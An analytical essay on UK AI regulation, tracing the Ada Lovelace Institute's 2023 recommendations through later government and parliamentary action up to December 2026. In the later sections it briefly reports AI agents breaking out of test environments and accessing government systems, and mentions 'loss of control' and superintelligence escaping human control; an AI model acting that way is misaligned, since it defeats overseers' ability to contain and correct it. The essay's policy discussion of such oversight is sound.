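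Now suppose that the voice model is general-purpose, that a bank and a chain of shops also use it to transcribe calls, and that it sometimes misses the word "not" in certain regional accents. A doctor who says a shadow is not suspicious is transcribed as saying the opposite. A bank customer who says they did not authorise a payment seems to admit to it, and a shopper's complaint makes no sense. The MHRA might hear about the hospital's error and the FCA about the bank's, but the shops have no regulator of their own. Each mistake looks like a local problem, and no one has an obvious reason to connect the three.

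Even if the MHRA traces the error to the voice model, it has limited options. It can act against the tool, which might protect patients but wouldn't help the bank's customers. The toolmaker can complain to its supplier or find another one, but if it uses the model through an API, only the supplier can repair it, and the supplier may be outside Britain. The government acknowledged in the white paper that defects in a foundation model "could quickly affect all adapted products" and that no single regulator was likely to have such models directly within its remit.

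A decent reply is that pressure on the companies that use a model can also reach its developer. Brown recalls a 1916 case in which a New York court held that the carmaker Buick should not have sold a car without testing its parts. By the same logic, the toolmaker should be responsible for the voice model, and would then demand a better one. That would help, but a carmaker can inspect a part more easily than a toolmaker can inspect a model. The toolmaker can test the model on sample recordings, but without information about the training data, it may not know which accents to test.

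The Institute's claim that regulators see only the point of use is also too broad, because data protection law can apply to developers. Brown notes that Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped the American developer of the chatbot Replika from processing Italians' personal data. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the ICO has set out scenarios for dividing responsibility between those who develop generative AI models and those who deploy them. Data protection law lets the ICO regulate how developers handle personal data, but gives it no general power to make them fix an unsafe model.

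Brown proposed that customers report faults to the developer and that the developer tell customers about changes to the model. This gets harder when anyone can download a model, because the developer may not know who is using it. More recently, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, proposed focusing accountability on infrastructure and supply chains while paying more attention to outcomes. Doing both seems right, because someone has to notice an error like the missing "not" before anyone can trace it.

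The Institute added that a small regulator might struggle to challenge companies as powerful as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Expertise was also moving to industry. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work there rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

### What the government should do first

Recommendation 13 was that the government immediately set aside money and parliamentary time for foundation models. The Institute expected that powers over developers, liability rules and compulsory reporting would all need new Acts, and if the government settled every detail first, it might then have to wait for parliamentary time.

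Some work could start without legislation. In recommendation 14 the Institute asked for a review of what was stopping regulators from enforcing existing law against foundation models, especially data protection, equality and intellectual property law. It called many popular models' compliance with these laws "questionable". Recommendation 15 was for the Taskforce to run small pilot projects, so that officials would rely less on industry for their understanding of AI. The suggestions were:

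- a public record of harms and failures, drawing on reports from regulators;
- tests of foundation models, and of products built on them;
- regular monitoring of compute, which is easier to track than data or talent and could give early warning of more capable models.

The Institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

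Recommendation 16, on reporting by developers, would have changed the most for the companies at the top of the supply chain. They would tell the government when they began a large training run, so that it could prepare for a more capable model. They would also provide access to training data, internal audit results, and supply chain information. In the voice model example, the training data might reveal the missing accents, and the supply chain information might show who else was at risk.

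Reporting would be voluntary or agreed by contract at first, and compulsory later. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research, and the Institute wanted to build on this. This is a practical way to start, but willing companies would reveal the most at first, and ministers might decide that voluntary reports were good enough.

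The government and the Institute were closer on reporting rules for foundation models than they seemed. The government had suggested that the law might require reports on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Institute wanted to go further and cover all "powerful" foundation models available in Britain, because it found the more common term "frontier" hard to define. But "powerful" is no easier to define, and a company would need some threshold to know whether it had to report.

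Recommendation 18 was the least urgent of the group. The Institute thought public investment could steer AI towards uses the market neglects, such as data analysis for local councils, but saw little point in paying for a British rival to GPT-4.

### What "AI safety" should include

Recommendation 17 called for the autumn summit to include people affected by AI and to define "AI safety" broadly. The Institute defined it as keeping people and society safe from the range of harms that AI causes today, and providing redress when those harms happen. Including redress makes this definition unusually broad; few people would use "road safety", for instance, to cover compensation after a crash. By October the Institute was worried about the summit, and its *Mission critical* (2023) noted that the agenda concentrated on technical methods for avoiding hypothetical "extreme risks".

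The Ada Lovelace Institute used reporting by developers as its main example of how familiar harms and "existential" risks call for the same institutions. An official worried about dangerous models and a regulator worried about discrimination would both want to know what data a developer had trained its model on, and neither could find out without some power over developers.

But institutions also need expertise, and the two kinds of risk require different expertise. The Institute's proposed tests of foundation models included whether a model outputs instructions for making a bomb and whether a product works well in medical diagnosis. Security specialists would have to run the first test, probably in secret. The second requires doctors and patient data, and hospitals should see the results. One organisation could employ both teams, but they would share little beyond access to the model.

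An agency with a limited budget also has to choose between addressing a common harm, such as biased recruitment software, and a catastrophe that may never happen, and a definition that includes both gives it no basis for choosing. British finance deals with a similar problem by dividing the work between the FCA, which protects consumers, and the Bank of England, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The Institute was probably right that regulators need information from developers and powers over them to address both kinds of risk, but that doesn't mean one body should do all the testing, or that the summit was wrong to concentrate on one kind.

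### The case for waiting

The government's best argument for delaying legislation was that too little was known about AI. This argument was strongest for foundation models, because researchers still disagreed about how they worked and what they could do. Roberts and colleagues offered some support for it with the example of the EU, which drafted its AI Act before large language models became prominent and then had to revise the draft to deal with them. The EU could do so only because the Act wasn't yet law, and a British Act passed in 2023 might have become just as outdated.

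The charity Carnegie UK (2024) took the opposite view and advised the government to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious risk before the proof is complete. It argued that companies update software too often for the usual ways of gathering evidence to keep up. Davies and Smakman argued that Britain could set up regulators early and adjust their functions as evidence came in. But the history they present supports their argument less than they suggest, because they also found that existing British regimes developed in response to harm.

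The case for waiting is much stronger against detailed safety requirements or liability rules than against reporting requirements. The first two could easily have been wrong in 2023, and expensive to correct. Reporting would give ministers the evidence they said they were waiting for, and an unnecessary report costs a large developer little. Less than a year after the white paper, the UK Government was examining the case for new responsibilities on developers of highly capable general-purpose systems.

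## Reception and UK policy from July 2023 to December 2026

Computer Weekly published a long, mostly sympathetic article on the Ada Lovelace Institute's report in 2023. It opened with the Institute's charge that the government's data reforms would worsen "an already-poor landscape of redress and accountability", and then went through most of the recommendations. The article included no response to the report from ministers and no criticism from industry. It also mentioned that the EHRC was calling for more money for regulators, and that Mick Whitley, a Labour backbencher, had introduced a bill on AI at work that resembled the trade unions' proposals.

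### The summit and the February 2024 response

At its summit in November 2023, the government turned the Foundation Model Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced models. This met part of recommendation 15, on pilot projects. Developers let AISI test their models voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute had accepted voluntary access as a first step, on the understanding that compulsory reporting would follow.

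The UK Government published its response to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It kept the five principles voluntary and left the duty to have regard to them under review, so recommendation 6 made little progress. Ministers asked a group of regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Outsiders could examine these plans, but this was a one-off exercise, and the Institute had wanted regular reports to Parliament against set measures.

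The government offered £10 million to help regulators build up their AI expertise, far short of the dramatic increase in funding proposed in recommendation 9. At least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI, so an even split would have given each less than £800,000.

In a bigger change, ministers now accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would probably need legal obligations at some point, though they wanted to understand the risks better first. This moved them towards recommendation 16, but they set no date for imposing the obligations.

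### Labour's promised bill

Labour won the election of July 2024 and seemed ready to set the date. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, it said it would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" AI models, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Such a law could have implemented recommendation 16 and perhaps granted some of the powers in recommendation 7. It would have done little to improve coverage, because rules for a handful of developers would not give a shift worker anywhere to complain.

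The government never published the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, not bias. This was close to the opposite of the broad definition of AI safety in recommendation 17. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has promoted his own AI bill, called the change "not helpful" in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026).

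Michael Birtwistle, who had contributed to the 2023 report, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. According to Computer Weekly, he said that AI was regulated in Britain "but only incidentally and not well", and that employment, recruitment and large parts of the public sector still had no regulator. The Institute had listed the same gaps in 2023.

Five weeks later Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament either. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that the government preferred narrower laws on particular problems, such as protecting children online. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) took this as all but confirming that the bill would not go ahead.

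Ministers may have felt little pressure from voters. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that most people do not rank AI as a priority on its own, but "suddenly people really care" when asked about its use in healthcare or benefit decisions. Computer Weekly reported the remark in *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*. If Strait is right, polls showing support for regulation, including the Institute's own, are weak evidence of how many people would change their vote over the issue.

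### Growth plans for regulators in early 2026

The government wrote to regulators about AI in January 2026, but not in the way recommendation 6 had proposed. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe AI-powered innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The letter to the aviation regulator, *AI-driven innovation* (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026), opened with a reminder that economic growth was "a top priority". The letters asked regulators to account for how they would help businesses use AI, whereas the Institute had wanted them to account publicly for how well they were reducing AI's risks.

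The minister also defended the white paper's basic design, saying the government still believed that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. Ministers were planning legislation to create sandboxes across the economy, where businesses could test new products under supervision. People harmed by AI still had no equivalent support, a gap the Institute had criticised in 2023.

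Regulators were more worried about money. Several told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, and that new statutory powers would not be enough without them. Computer Weekly's headline, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, resembled recommendation 9. Regulators have an interest in saying they lack resources, but AWO had reached a similar view of the ICO and the EHRC.

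### The human rights committee's proposals

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee concluded that existing law was patchy and confused, that many people harmed by AI could not get redress, and that powerful developers were free to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems.

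Its main demand was a dedicated AI bill. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the bill should:

- place heavier obligations on riskier systems and lighter ones on the rest;
- ban some uses outright and require approval in advance for others that pose a high risk to human rights;
- make every company in the supply chain check for unacceptable risks, according to its role;
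- require organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people;
- create a single independent AI regulator with power to impose sanctions.

Several of these proposals resemble the Institute's. The committee thought responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, the idea behind recommendation 8. The new regulator would be the central place to raise concerns about AI, a role the Institute had proposed for an ombudsman. The committee also said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement in a decision. Employers can use such a presence as a loophole under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

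The similarity doesn't show that the Institute persuaded anyone. Birtwistle was one of many witnesses, and the proposals also resemble the EU's AI Act, which the committee called a possible starting point for the supply chain duties.

The committee also went well beyond the 2023 report. The Institute had been willing to keep the existing regulators and add a backstop for the areas they missed, whereas the committee wanted one body to oversee AI as a whole. This proposal faces the white paper's objection that a new regulator would clash with existing ones. The committee's bans, which had no equivalent in the Institute's recommendations, would be more drastic still. In a passage Rijo quotes, the committee says they would cover the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that risk widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control.

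Ministers initially left open whether to regulate AI further. Two days after the committee published, a government spokesperson said that people "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later, Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

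The government's formal reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. Three days later, ten organisations and experts, among them Public Law Project and Privacy International, complained to Burnham that none had arrived. Their letter, which Open Rights Group published as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), asked for a bill much like the committee's. In early December the government was still not offering an AI bill.

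### An AI clause in the cyber security bill

Meanwhile the government had started to use a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyber attacks and "loss of control", when an AI system acts beyond its instructions. They were looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses and how others could learn from them.

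Within days the government tabled a new clause. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

If Smith's description is right, this is the closest any government has come to recommendation 7, which asked for powers to demand information from developers. Someone in Britain could now examine the voice model in the earlier example, which misses the word "not", without relying on the supplier's goodwill. But the Institute wanted these powers for regulators across the economy. Narayan had presented the changes as protection for essential services, so a hospital's transcription errors might qualify, while those at a chain of shops probably would not. Officials would also decide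 when to inspect, and the person harmed would gain no new remedy. The power could also be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

Narayan's statement also shows why ministers might want such a power. Over the previous few weeks, the government had been working with AI companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. It succeeded, and AISI was testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But AISI would not have needed these talks if the law had given it the right to test the models.

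### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this point in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised AISI's expertise but noted that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI disagrees with it and considers its model less safe.

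The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Most of them have at least a partial counterpart in the 2023 report:

| Gap identified by the committee in 2026 | Closest recommendation from the Institute in 2023 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | 17, in part (a broad definition of AI safety) |
| No statutory power to get access to models | 7 and 16 |
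| No independent verification of safety claims | 12 and 15 |
| Weak controls on training and on use inside the company | 16, in part (notice of large training runs) |
| No safety evidence required before release | 7 |
| No mandatory incident reporting | 15, in part (a public record of harms) |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | 7, in part |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | None |
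| Inadequate liability and redress | 4 and 8 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None (Farmer and Parker had asked for it in 2021) |

The partial matches and the blanks mostly reflect how much the technology had changed. By late 2026 the committee could cite AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It was also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and are hard to control after release. In 2023 the Institute was mainly concerned with faults that spread from a model to the products built on it, so it had less reason to ask what a developer does with a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

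The committee did not think a single AI law would be enough. It suggested five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be far stronger than the duty to have regard, which ministers had put off since 2023, and would fall on developers rather than regulators.

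### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons select committees and questions the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this a potential tipping point. Britain was due to hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails that countries should accept:

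- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The second guardrail is close to recommendation 16, and the third overlaps with the Institute's proposals for assurance and testing. Neither was a legal requirement in Britain. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with evaluating their models, but the companies could decline. None of the four guardrails mentions redress, which the Institute had included in its definition of AI safety.

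He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The sum is 50 times what regulators were offered in 2024, and it repeats the pattern Sanchez-Graells had noticed with the Taskforce, when new money mostly bypassed regulators.

Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international safeguards before introducing dedicated domestic legislation. In 2023 the Institute had wanted roughly the reverse, with domestic rules to give international agreements some force. Burnham's approach could also be slow, because President Trump rejected the global rules Burnham was proposing, as Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) noted in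 September.

### Reynolds's case against a separate law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest defence of this policy in a BBC interview on 6 December. His main worry was that a British law could lead to the country losing access to the most advanced models, which come first from the United States and later from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that this would be "counter-productive". He added that no single country could solve the problem by legislating for itself. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away.

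Reynolds also rejected mandatory independent checks before release and defended Britain's reliance on sector regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The interview followed a week of public warnings about AI from the prime minister and the head of MI6 (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026).

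This argument has some merit. The business committee itself accepted that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. A company that finds British rules too burdensome can release its model everywhere else first, making British hospitals and businesses wait. The talks over AISI's access suggest that the government's position was already fairly weak.

But the strength of the argument depends on what the law would require. A company might well delay a release to avoid months of waiting for approval, which the human rights committee's plan might require. It seems less likely to give up the British market to avoid reporting a serious incident or sharing test results it already has. If even light obligations would drive developers away, the government's own clause in the cyber security bill, with its broad powers of inspection, carries the same risk.

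Reynolds's reply also does not address most of the 2023 report. It concerns the companies that build frontier models, whereas many of the Institute's recommendations concern British employers, lenders and government departments that use AI. An AI ombudsman, a regulator for recruitment software or a bigger budget for the EHRC would not require the consent of any developer in California. Sector-based oversight works well for mortgage applicants, who have the FCA, but does not help shift workers, whose sector has no equivalent regulator.
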